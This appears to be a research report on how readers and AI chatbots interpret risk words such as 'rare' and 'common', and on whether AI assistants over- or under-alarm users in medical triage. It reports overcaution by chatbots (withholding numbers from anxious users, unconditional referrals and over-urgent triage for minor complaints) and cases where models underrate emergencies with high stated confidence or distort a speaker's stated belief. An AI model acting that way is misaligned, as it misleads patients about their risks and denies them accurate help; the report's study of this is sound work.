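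Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations should drop the words and give numbers, partly for a reason that doesn't depend on their experiment. When an analyst writes "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word. It doesn't show how uncertain the analyst is about this event, though a reader could easily think it does. An analyst who is fairly sure that the probability is between 83% and 87% has to write the same thing as one who can't narrow it down further than 60–90%. If analysts gave only numbers, they could use the width of the range to show how confident they are in the estimate.

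Some speakers resist attaching numbers to their words. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that wrote numbers beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts at first objected that the numbers would look like the result of a calculation, but they got used to the practice. According to Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements.

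### Side effects: when the definition is far from ordinary usage

The European terms put much more strain on readers than "likely" does, because the definitions are so far from what people ordinarily mean. In a trial at two cardiac rehabilitation clinics in Leeds, 120 patients on statins, which lower cholesterol, read about one possible side effect of their own medicine. Some read that constipation was "common" and others that it affected 2.5% of patients. For pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, the choice was between "rare" and 0.04%. The patients then estimated how likely the side effect was. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, give the averages:

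| Side effect | True figure | Estimate after reading the word | Estimate after reading the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read the words overestimated the risk of constipation by a factor of about 14 and the risk of pancreatitis by a factor of 450. Those who read the numbers also overestimated, by factors of about 3 and 50, so numbers don't guarantee accurate estimates when the true risk is tiny. A few high guesses can raise the average a lot when the right answer is 0.04%. But the two groups differed only in what they had read, and reading words instead of numbers made the error several times larger.

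Other trials had similar results. Yang and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on official drug information and concluded with moderate certainty that these words inflate perceived risk. Their main reservation is that researchers measured what people believed but seldom what they did. An earlier meta-analysis, *Words or numbers?*, found ten randomised trials, all by two groups of British researchers. In these trials, people who read numbers instead of words said they were somewhat more likely to take the medicine, and a stated intention is at least closer to behaviour than a belief about risk.

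Misunderstanding a risk term can change a patient's decision. Suppose a drug makes 5% of patients nauseous and its leaflet correctly calls nausea "common". Out of 1,000 patients, 50 will feel sick. A patient who takes "common" to mean 58.7%, the lay average that Andreadis and colleagues calculated, expects 587, nearly twelve times too many.

If nausea would do her 100 units of harm and going without the drug would do her 20, her warning threshold is 20%. The true likelihood of nausea is 5%, so her expected harm from it is 5 and she should take the drug. But she thinks the likelihood is 58.7%, which raises the expected harm to about 59, so she refuses the drug and accepts a harm of 20 to avoid an expected harm of 5. If the leaflet had said "5 in 100", she might still have overestimated the likelihood about threefold, like the statin patients who read a number for constipation. Her estimate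 would then have been about 16%, below her threshold, and she would have taken the drug.

In this case, the leaflet's "common" matches the actual risk under the published definition, but a reader who has a different definition in mind, or doesn't know one exists, may still misunderstand it.

Even readers who know the definition may not learn enough from the word. "Common" covers a tenfold range, from 1% to 10%, so a patient who would accept a risk of up to 4% can't tell whether the actual risk is 2% or 8%. Leaflets often make this harder by printing only the upper limit, as in "may affect up to 1 in 10 people".

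### Adding the number without removing the word

European guidance later recommended that leaflets print the number beside the word, though Yang and colleagues cite an audit in which only 66 of 100 leaflets for frequently dispensed products used the recommended format. Peter Knapp of the University of York and his colleagues tested this combination of word and number on 339 visitors to a cancer charity's website, who read about the side effects of paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Are people's perceived risks of medicine side effects affected by the words* (2014), some people read "May affect more than 1 in 10 people", and others read the same sentence with "Very common:" in front of it.

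Adding the word raised the average estimate for every side effect people were asked about, and the increase was statistically significant for four of them. Changing "may" to "will" had no material effect. Knapp cautions in *Judging the risk of medicine* (University of York, 2015) that this was a single study of one medicine, with participants recruited online. A smaller, earlier experiment by his group found that adding a label to an exact figure improved accuracy for one side effect and made no significant difference for the others.

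"More than 1 in 10" is true of an effect that affects 90% of patients, so a reader who answers 50% hasn't contradicted it. The words "very common" may have helped her guess how far above 10% the figure was. "Common" and the weaker terms have upper limits, so this explanation doesn't apply to answers above those limits.

*How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?* surveyed 1,003 adults in England, also using the combined format. Of them, 45% thought that a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them, although the format puts the risk at 1 in 10 at most. The answer options were also undefined words, so this doesn't necessarily show a serious misreading. Someone who understood the 10% might still call it "likely" if the effect was kidney failure.

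### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement about combining words with numbers arises because studies compare the combination with different alternatives. The combination did better than words alone in the IPCC studies, in Wintle's and in Mandel and Irwin's. It also did better in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, an experiment in which people imagined that they had advanced colon cancer and read about the side effects of chemotherapy. Their average estimate of the risk was 67.5% when a side effect was described as "common", and 33.6% when "10 out of 100" was added. The results conflict only when the combination is compared with numbers alone. It made no difference in the NATO experiment and did worse in the paclitaxel trial.

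The most likely explanation is that the definitions differ in how close they are to ordinary usage. Most people would put "likely" between 60% and 90% anyway, so the NATO range matches what they already take the word to mean. But "common" seems to conflict with "up to 1 in 10", so readers have to decide which to believe.

The colon cancer figures give a rough measure of how much the word still influenced readers who also saw a number. For "common", the average estimate was 67.5% with the word alone and 33.6% when readers also saw 10%, which is about 41% of the way from the stated number to the word-only average. For "very common", the average was 74.9% with the word alone and 53.7% when readers also saw 40 out of 100, which is about 39% of the way. These results probably overstate the word's effect, because some people misread numbers too and the experiment had no group that saw only numbers.

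Individual readers also may not have answered near the average. For "common", the answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points with the number and 20 without it, as one would expect if many people adopted the 10% while others ignored it and went by the word. A designer should therefore expect the combination to work well for some readers and hardly at all for others.

Placement explains why definitions behind a link or a mouse-over fail, but not why the NATO and paclitaxel results conflict. In both, the number came right after the word. Putting the number first might reduce the word's influence, and Yang and colleagues advise against letting the word dominate, but none of these experiments tested that order.

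The readers and their tasks also differed. People on a cancer charity's website may have been thinking about their own treatment or a relative's, and they had to estimate how often a side effect would occur. Mandel and Irwin's participants had no stake in the forecast and only had to say what an analyst meant. People can easily report someone else's number without believing it. A worried patient asking a chatbot about her own medicine is more like the readers in the paclitaxel trial, so that trial's result should get more weight for health questions, even though it comes from one experiment.

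### Definitions taken from ordinary usage

If readers won't learn the official definitions, the definitions could be changed to match what readers already take the words to mean. Committees write most official lists, but Wintle and colleagues built one from the answers of 809 members of the public, who gave a lowest, best and highest number for each of the seven terms in Directive 203. In one version, the border between two neighbouring terms is the number that people chose equally often as their best estimate for both. Another version also uses the lowest and highest numbers, on the assumption that a value suits a word less well the further it is from the person's best estimate.

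The results were fairly close to the directive. People used "likely" and "unlikely" a little more strongly than the official ranges suggest, averaging 75% and 22%, compared with midpoints of 67.5% and 32.5%. They were more cautious at the ends of the scale, placing "almost no chance" higher than the directive does and "almost certainly" lower.

Readers can understand a vocabulary of this kind without training or opening the table. It is only a limited improvement on a sensible official list, however, because Directive 203 is already close to ordinary usage. When readers saw only the words, 59% of their best estimates fell inside its ranges. Moving the borders a few points might raise that share slightly, while putting the range in brackets raised it to 82%. Better definitions can only bring the ranges closer to the average reader's interpretation, and the main problem is that readers interpret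 the words differently.

Choosing words to match readers' understanding would help much more in medicine, where the gap between official definitions and readers' estimates is so wide, but ordinary language has too few words for small risks. The average reader takes "rare" to mean 10%, so a side effect with a likelihood of 5% or less would need a word that implies less risk. Mosteller and Youtz found that even "never" and "impossible" averaged 1%, which would leave no everyday words for the three lowest European bands. Most lay people couldn't supply distinct expressions for the various low risks of surgery when researchers asked for them. In *Society's understanding and perception of risk descriptors in medicine*, Webster and Rubin set out to find which words patients' leaflets should use for each European band, and sensibly allowed for using none by adding "if at all".

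These small differences can decide what a patient should do. If a fatal reaction is given a harm score of 100,000 and changing to another drug a score of 20, the warning threshold is a 0.02% chance of a fatal reaction. A 0.01% chance is then acceptable and a 1% chance is fifty times the threshold, but a vocabulary based on how lay readers interpret words on average would have to use the same words for both.

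It also isn't certain that lay usage is fixed enough to copy. The women in follow-up for breast cancer who had to choose between 1 in 100 and smaller risks mostly took "rare" to mean 1 in 10,000. A vocabulary built from their answers would be quite similar to the European one, unlike one built from answers on a percentage scale. And while the leaflets keep their present terms, a chatbot that followed lay usage might call a side effect "rare" when the leaflet in the box calls it "common", which would give the patient good reason to think that one of them was wrong.

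Whatever readers understand by the words, official definitions still let someone check whether the speaker's terms are calibrated. Mandel and Irwin, who would prefer to abolish lists of defined terms, accept that a list can steer writers away from the vaguest expressions, provided it doesn't include one, such as "realistic possibility", which British intelligence has used. But a speaker who gives numbers can be checked without a list, and more precisely, because forecasts of 12% and 28% no longer count as the same prediction.

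## What do AI systems mean by the same words?

A chatbot may use "rare" for a side effect with a probability such as 4%, but the European definition allows at most 0.1%, and the average lay reader thinks of about 10%. The same reply can therefore overstate a risk by one of these standards and understate it by another. To find what numbers models associate with such words, researchers have either asked a model what a word means or asked it to choose a word for a known probability.

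### Asking a chatbot what "rare" means

In March 2025, Jackson and colleagues sent 800 simulated patient questions about ten probability terms to each of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Half of the questions concerned a severe condition, and half had anxious wording.

Most answers contained no number. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. Severity multiplied the odds of an answer without a number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. At the latter ratio, a chatbot that gives no number in half of its answers to calm questions would give none in 82% of its answers to anxious ones. Grok gave no number in about 61% of its answers to calm questions and 91% of its answers to anxious ones.

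Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer and slightly easier to read, but they contained fewer numbers, even though most people say they want numbers. Some of the answers without numbers may not have been refusals, since a chatbot that explained "rare" in other words would also count as giving no number.

In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues told the chatbots to answer with a single percentage. The table compares the chatbots' answers with the European definitions and the lay averages from the pooled health studies.

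| Term | European definition | Lay average | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Very common | over 10% | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8–80.0% |
| Unlikely | none | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0–20.5% |
| Possible | none | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8–55.5% |
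| Likely | none | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8–74.2% |
| Very likely | none | 84.3% | 82.2% | 77.0–90.0% |

The chatbots and lay readers gave similar estimates for "likely" and "unlikely". The chatbots' estimates for "common" and "possible" varied widely. For "common", Gemini gave 65.5% and Claude gave 16.5%.

The averages for "common" support Jackson and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbots were closer to lay readers than to the European definitions. However, Claude's 16.5% is 6.5 percentage points above the top of the European range and 42 below the lay average, and Grok's 24.5% is also nearer to the European range. For "rare", the chatbots' average is 42 times the European upper limit but less than half the lay average. The chatbots' estimates mostly fell between the European definitions and the lay estimates, as one might expect of systems trained on both drug leaflets and ordinary conversation.

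Words without a European definition have official meanings elsewhere, and the chatbots' numbers fit some of them. Their 82.2% for "very likely" is within the US intelligence range of 80–95% but below the climate scale's minimum of 90%. Their 19.2% for "unlikely" fits the climate scale but is just below the US intelligence range, which starts at 20%.

All the figures in the table are for mild conditions and calmly worded questions. When the condition was severe or the wording anxious, the number changed significantly in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term. A chatbot's number for a term can depend on how severe the harm is, as a human reader's can. This may no longer be true, because all four chatbots are now old.

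### From a word to a number and back

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including the much newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and repeated each question ten times. They compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz published in 1990.

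On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and their estimates for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were close to people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also differed from each other more on this word than on any other.

For most of the other words, the models' numbers were a little higher than people's. The average answers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96% for the models and 85% for people, a difference of about 5 points per word. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the difference was 1 or 2 points per word.

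According to the paper's abstract, models inflate negative words in particular, such as "unlikely". The tests in the body of the paper give much weaker support for this. The extra inflation of negative words, which Petridis and colleagues call marginal, averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was borderline statistically significant. It was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

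Even the general upward shift depends on which people the models are compared with. In Wintle and colleagues' 2019 survey, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 97%, slightly more than the models' total. In the pooled health studies, they add up to about 90%. The models' total is therefore within the range of human studies, and it isn't clear that models assign these two words higher probabilities than people do today.

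Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability phrases consistently. They gave the model a probability and asked for a word or phrase to describe it, then asked in a separate query what probability that phrase stood for. If a model described 20% as "unlikely" and then put "unlikely" at 15%, its error was 5 percentage points. They ran this test 150 times on each model.

A model that always answered 50% would have an average error of 25 points. Some error is unavoidable if a model uses only a few round numbers. With k evenly spaced answers, each covers a band 100/k points wide, and the average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, or 25/k points. GPT-5.5 had an average error of 4.5 points. It used 15 different numbers, so its error could hardly have been below 1.7 points.

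Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 6.6 points, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 15.0. Four models did worse than the 25-point error they would have had by always answering 50%: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. For Mistral-7B, the returned numbers were no closer to the originals than chance would explain. Model size seems to matter a lot, since the error rose from 4.6 points for GPT-5 to 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano.

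"Unlikely" therefore seems to have a stable meaning for large models, but it may not for some small ones. Some of the small models' trouble was with the task itself. For example, when GPT-5.4 nano had to explain its answer, it once reversed the scale and put "impossible" at 90%.

A low average error doesn't show that a model is reliable about small risks. If 1% came back as 5%, the error would be only 4 percentage points, but the stated risk would be five times the original. The test also used only whole numbers, so it included no likelihoods between 0% and 1%, where three of the five European bands lie.

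### Choosing a word for a forecast

Chatbots often have to describe a risk based on some evidence, whereas users seldom ask them to define "unlikely". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues simulated the more common situation with nine models. GPT-5.4 was the most advanced, and most of the others were small open models.

They imagined a forecasting program that gives 100 slightly different estimates of a probability instead of a single one. To produce the estimates, they drew random numbers from a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. They set its shape with two numbers. The mode, m, is the most probable value, and the sample size, k, stands for the amount of data behind the forecast. The usual parameters of the curve are then

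α = m(k − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1.

With m = 0.25 and k = 50, α is 13 and β is 37, and most of the estimates fall between about 15% and 39%. If k is 950 instead, most fall between 22% and 28%. Both forecasts give a likelihood of about 25%, but the one based on more data deserves more confidence.

Combining ten values of m with ten of k gave 100 forecasts. For each forecast, the model read the 100 estimates and a short description of a situation, such as a flood or a severe drug reaction. It then chose one of seven terms from the climate scale to describe the likelihood, and one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", to describe how certain the forecast was.

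To score the choices, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared every pair of forecasts that a model had described with different words. The model got a full point if the stronger word went with the higher number, as when it called a 15% forecast "unlikely" and a 65% forecast "likely". It got half a point if the numbers were equal and none if the stronger word went with the lower number. The score was the share of possible points, with a deduction for any words on the list that the model never used. Before the deduction, a perfect order scores 1 and random choices score about 0.5.

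GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and gave the same words every time it saw the same input. The next best models, two versions of Qwen3, scored 0.78 and 0.70. For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the forecast.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the test with m and k stated in the prompt, in case the models had struggled to work out the spread of 100 raw numbers. No model improved, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words.

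However, the score of 0.37 probably understates GPT-5.4's performance. The score ranked forecasts by k, which doesn't always match the visible spread of the estimates. A forecast with m = 5% and k = 50 has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, while one with m = 45% and k = 150 has a standard deviation of 4.0 points. A model that rated the 45% forecast as less certain would be right about the spread but lose points. Ranking the forecasts by spread instead raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

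The forecasts were also all fairly precise, with standard deviations of at most 7 points. "Completely uncertain" suited none of them, yet a model lost points for never using it. GPT-5.4 was still much worse at expressing confidence in the estimate than at expressing likelihood, but the experiment doesn't establish how bad it would be with a wider range of forecasts. (Confidence in an answer is a separate matter, on which Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted a value of 36% to GPT-4o's "very likely", based on how often its answers were right, compared with 85% for human readers.)

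Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared each choice with the midpoint of the published range for that word. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and even an ideal choice of words from the climate scale would be off by about 6. Seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points, while a model that always answered "about as likely as not" would have been off by 25.

All nine models tended to choose words that overstated the likelihood. For GPT-5.4 the tendency came to a single percentage point.

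The word list also affected the results. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues offered five likelihood words instead of seven, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.96 to 0.79. In ordinary conversation, a chatbot has no list and could use a phrase that isn't on any scale, such as "it's possible but I wouldn't worry."

An earlier test used simpler raw data. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) showed GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked how likely the next one was to be below 99. GPT-4 could choose from five phrases ranging from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not". It did better than chance on such questions, but it often chose the same phrase when the probability had changed. GPT-5.4's results suggest that larger models have since improved at this, though the two tests were too different to compare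 directly.

### Other languages, other speakers

Tang and colleagues put 17 expressions of probability into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", asked five models how probable the event was, and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the survey on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. In *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the researchers' own institute, Ballon gives 13 of 17 for the version published in *npj Complexity* in 2026. People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 put it at about four-fifths.

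Tang and colleagues also translated some of the sentences into Chinese. GPT-4's typical answer for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between the two languages, and its answer for "we doubt" differed by 40. GPT-3.5's answer for "we doubt" differed by 65 points. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", and "we suspect that it is a military airfield" means that it probably is one. If the translation used this verb, the models may have understood it well enough, and the gap would come from a difference between the languages. A defined vocabulary would then need a separate list for each language, since translating the English terms could reverse their meaning.

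ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, differed from the survey on 12 of the 17 expressions. But the people in the survey judged English expressions, so this doesn't show that ERNIE-4 would mislead Chinese readers. The other studies of models' risk words were in English or didn't compare languages, and there is very little evidence about other languages.

The GPT models' answers varied less when the sentence was about "he" or "she". For some expressions, the models gave the same number in every sentence. Ballon reports that the researchers attribute this to formulaic sentences about men and women in the training data. A simpler explanation may be that the test sentences themselves were less varied. In the preprint, the sentences with "he" and "she" were all about everyday habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral sentences ranged from film festivals to military airfields.

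It is also unclear what the question in this study measures. The researchers told a model that "they will probably launch before us" and asked what probability the model itself gave to the launch. A model might answer with the probability it takes "probably" to mean, or with its own estimate of how likely the launch is.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two things. They attributed each claim to a named speaker, as in "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. To set a human standard for 14 expressions, they asked 94 people about claims that nobody could check, such as whether someone's boss had two pets. Seven of the ten models tested gave similar numbers.

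Belem and colleagues then used claims that people and models could know to be true or false, such as facts of geography. Whether a claim was true should not have affected the answer, because the speaker's "unlikely" expresses the same doubt either way. But the models' numbers depended on whether the claim was true, much more than people's did.

In June 2024 the researchers also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure. In one, scientists believed it "probable" that human activity was the main cause of climate change, and ChatGPT began its headline with "Scientists Conclude". In the other, scientists believed it "probable" that early vaccination raised the chances of autism, and ChatGPT used the phrase "Possible Link".

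The weaker vaccine headline was arguably better for the public, since the evidence is strongly against such a link, but it poorly reported what the scientists in the passage believed. The same problem could arise when a patient asks an assistant to summarise her surgeon's letter. If the surgeon wrote that nerve damage was "unlikely" and the model's training data suggested otherwise, the summary might make the risk sound greater. The model could be right, for example if the surgeon was out of date, or wrong, for example if the surgeon knew something about this patient that the model didn't. The patient can't judge which unless the summary separates the surgeon's estimate from the model's. The models in this experiment are old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

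### When the same habit overstates or understates a risk

These studies seem to disagree about the direction of the models' errors. Petridis and colleagues warn that when a model writes "side effects are unlikely", readers will think the risk is smaller than the model's estimate. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models overstate likelihoods. Jackson and colleagues found that the models' numbers were far above the European definitions, though mostly below lay people's interpretations.

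Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate cases where the model reads a word from cases where it writes one. Suppose a model takes "unlikely" to mean 22% and its user takes it to mean 17%. If the model describes a 22% risk as "unlikely", the user will think it is 17%, so the reply understates the risk. If a doctor writes "unlikely" to mean 17% and the user asks the model for a number, the same interpretation means the model's answer will be 22%, which overstates the risk.

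Petridis and colleagues measured how models interpret single words, so their warning about how models write holds only if a model uses "unlikely" for the same probabilities that it gives when asked what the word means. Their test with numbers and words suggests that large models roughly do this and some small ones don't.

The overstatement that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found comes mostly from small models. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B were in both studies, and in the test by Petridis and colleagues neither did better than answering 50% every time. GPT-5.4 was also in both, and its words overstated the likelihood by only one point. These studies don't show that today's large models have a strong general tendency to overstate or understate when they use "likely" and "unlikely". For words such as "rare" and "common", the result depends much more on what the models' usage is compared against.

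| Result | Against an official definition | Against lay readers | Against the model's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots reading "rare" | At least 42 times too high | Less than half | Not tested |
| Four chatbots reading "common" | At least 3.6 times too high | 22 points lower | Not tested |
| 19 models reading "likely" and "unlikely" | Not tested | About 5 points higher than in 1990, or about the same as in 2019 | Average error under 8 points for the ten most consistent models, across all words they chose |
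| GPT-4 reading "likely" | Not tested | About 13 points higher | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 choosing likelihood words | About 8 points from the midpoints | Not tested | Almost always in the right order |

No study has tested one model against all three yardsticks, and a model that does well on one may do poorly on another. GPT-5.4, for example, came close to the climate scale's ranges, but most readers misunderstand that scale's words when they see no definitions.

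One reply can mislead different readers in opposite directions. Suppose the evidence now supports a 4% likelihood of a stomach bleed for the user with the blood thinner, and an AI system calls it "rare", which fits the 4.2% that the four chatbots gave for the word. If the user takes "rare" to mean 10%, she overestimates the risk but rightly changes painkillers, since 4% is still above her warning threshold of 2%. But if she forwards the reply to a pharmacist who reads "rare" as the European scale defines it, he will take the likelihood to be at most 0.1% and see no reason to change the prescription. She will then face an expected loss of 40 to avoid a loss of 20.

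A chatbot's number for "common" can be much too high and still be more useful than the word alone. Suppose the patient whose drug makes 5% of people nauseous, and who would refuse it if the likelihood were above 20%, asks a chatbot what "common" means in her leaflet. If the chatbot answers 36%, the average in the medical study, she refuses a drug she should take, as she would have done without asking. If it answers 16.5%, as Claude did, she takes the drug, even though that number is more than three times the actual risk.

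## Do AI assistants alarm their users too much or too little?

A chatbot usually says "rare" or "likely" within a longer answer, which may also urge the user to see a doctor, list the signs of a stroke or remind her that she is talking to a machine. Any of these can worry or calm her more than a single word. In most tests of whole answers, assistants are too cautious about minor complaints. They underrate serious complaints less often, but those mistakes do more harm, and the same assistant can make both kinds.

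### Disclaimers and referrals

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often AI models tell users that the model is not a doctor. They gave language models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions drawn from common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also gave models that can read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions. Each model responded to each of its prompts three times in early 2025.

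The share of answers to the medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, to 0.97% for 2025 models. About three-fifths of GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers were in answers about mental health. Only 0.3% of its answers about medicines and their interactions had one, so the decline removed little protection for users who ask about taking two medicines together.

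For images, the reported disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in 2025, still added a disclaimer for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

Leaving out a disclaimer doesn't by itself under-alarm the user, because "I am an AI and not a doctor" gives no information about how likely or severe a harm is. At most it lowers her confidence in the answer, and if the model always includes it, it does so for good and bad answers alike. A disclaimer might protect her from under-alarm when a chatbot wrongly calls a mole harmless, and from over-alarm when it wrongly suggests cancer. Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in disclaimers dangerous for patients, but they studied what models wrote without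 measuring what readers believed.

They also didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, and that advice is still nearly universal. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 for their 2026 study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. Of the 908 answers, 97% referred the user to a medical professional, though some only advised seeing a doctor if the symptoms got worse.

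A doctor and a psychologist sorted the questions by urgency, and the models gave stronger referrals for more urgent ones. Their advice still erred at both low and high urgency. Of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions, for which online advice would have been enough at first, at least 57% (calculated from the published counts) unconditionally told the user to see a professional. Only 15 of the 308 told the user to go urgently.

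Of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions, all but four explicitly told the user to see a professional. But GPT-4o recommended urgent care in only 23 of its 227 answers, and two of those were to low-urgency questions, so it recommended urgent care for at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency questions. Its answers to the remaining questions, at least 19, didn't tell the user to hurry, and two of those answers didn't explicitly tell the user to see a professional.

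These counts depend on GPT-4o, which graded all the answers, including its own. It agreed only moderately with doctors for three of the four models, and the AI graders used the category "see a doctor if it gets worse" less often than the doctors did. The share of minor complaints with an unconditional referral may therefore be somewhat lower than reported. Reis and colleagues also didn't check whether the medical advice was correct.

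### Too much care and too little

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care, and from whom. Triage advice combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity and the burden of seeking help, so a chatbot that recommends too much care may have estimated the likelihood correctly but set its warning threshold too low. But a user told to go to hospital will probably conclude that she is in danger.

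OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Among cases with a single correct level, it recommended too little care in 33 of 64 emergencies and too much in 83 of 128 cases where the patient could have stayed at home. It recommended an ordinary appointment in most of those 83 cases and the emergency department in none of them. The paper's abstract reports the shares it got right, which were 48% of the emergencies and 35% of the stay-at-home cases.

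Psychiatric cases gave a different result. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 cases written with the help of a language model and checked by a psychiatrist. For each case, the chatbot received one long message with all the relevant facts and chose one of four triage levels.

| Correct level of care | ChatGPT Health, general medicine | 15 chatbots, psychiatry |
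|---|---|---|
| Home or routine care | 64.8% too urgent | 53.8% too urgent |
| Appointment within weeks (medicine) or one week (psychiatry) | 7.0% wrong | 80.4% too urgent |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 23.1% wrong | 47.6% too urgent |
| Emergency | 51.6% not urgent enough | 5.5% not urgent enough |

In the psychiatric test, 763 of the 786 errors overstated how urgently the patient needed care. In the other 23, a chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for an emergency. The chatbots often recognised that these patients were getting much worse, but discounted this because the patients weren't actively suicidal or violent. When asked, the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 that understated the urgency.

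Some of the apparent excess alarm in the middle of the scale may reflect reasonable disagreement about the right level. When 50 clinicians rated the cases, two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time, and they agreed less on the intermediate levels than on the extremes. But the chatbots still did worst on the one-week cases when Weilnhammer and colleagues included only cases on which at least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed.

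### How firm is the 51.6%?

The estimate of how often ChatGPT Health underrates emergencies comes from four cases of two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health underrated no emergencies in 128 further answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The errors are good evidence that it can miss an emergency that develops gradually, but they come from too few cases to show that it misses half of all emergencies.

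*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four cases. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D and did not allow questions, the models underrated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's wording but required a letter, it was 21%.

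Every free-text answer counted as a miss had been scored as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. This answer is sensible for someone who follows all of it, but it looks like a failure to recognise an emergency when it is scored as one letter. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers thought that two from the disputed cases were safe, and didn't share the original study's view that the asthma case had to go straight to the emergency department.

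Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also create failures. The same group had earlier tested GPT-5.2 on a newly written asthma case. It chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. A test of a chatbot's warnings should therefore use the kind of answer that users will read.

Even so, a conditional answer requires the patient to find the condition that applies to her, when she may be frightened or in pain. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" to ChatGPT-5.5. The reply told her to sit down and sip water, then listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, and only at the end asked the questions that would have shown which advice she needed. Such a reply can alarm some readers too much and others too little,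 depending on which paragraph they remember.

### When the answer is free text

Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on conversations they reconstructed from real medical exchanges. At each of 269 points in these conversations, the right next step was to ask for more information, advise self-care, or recommend either a routine appointment or urgent care. The models wrote ordinary replies, which GPT-5.5 then sorted into these four categories.

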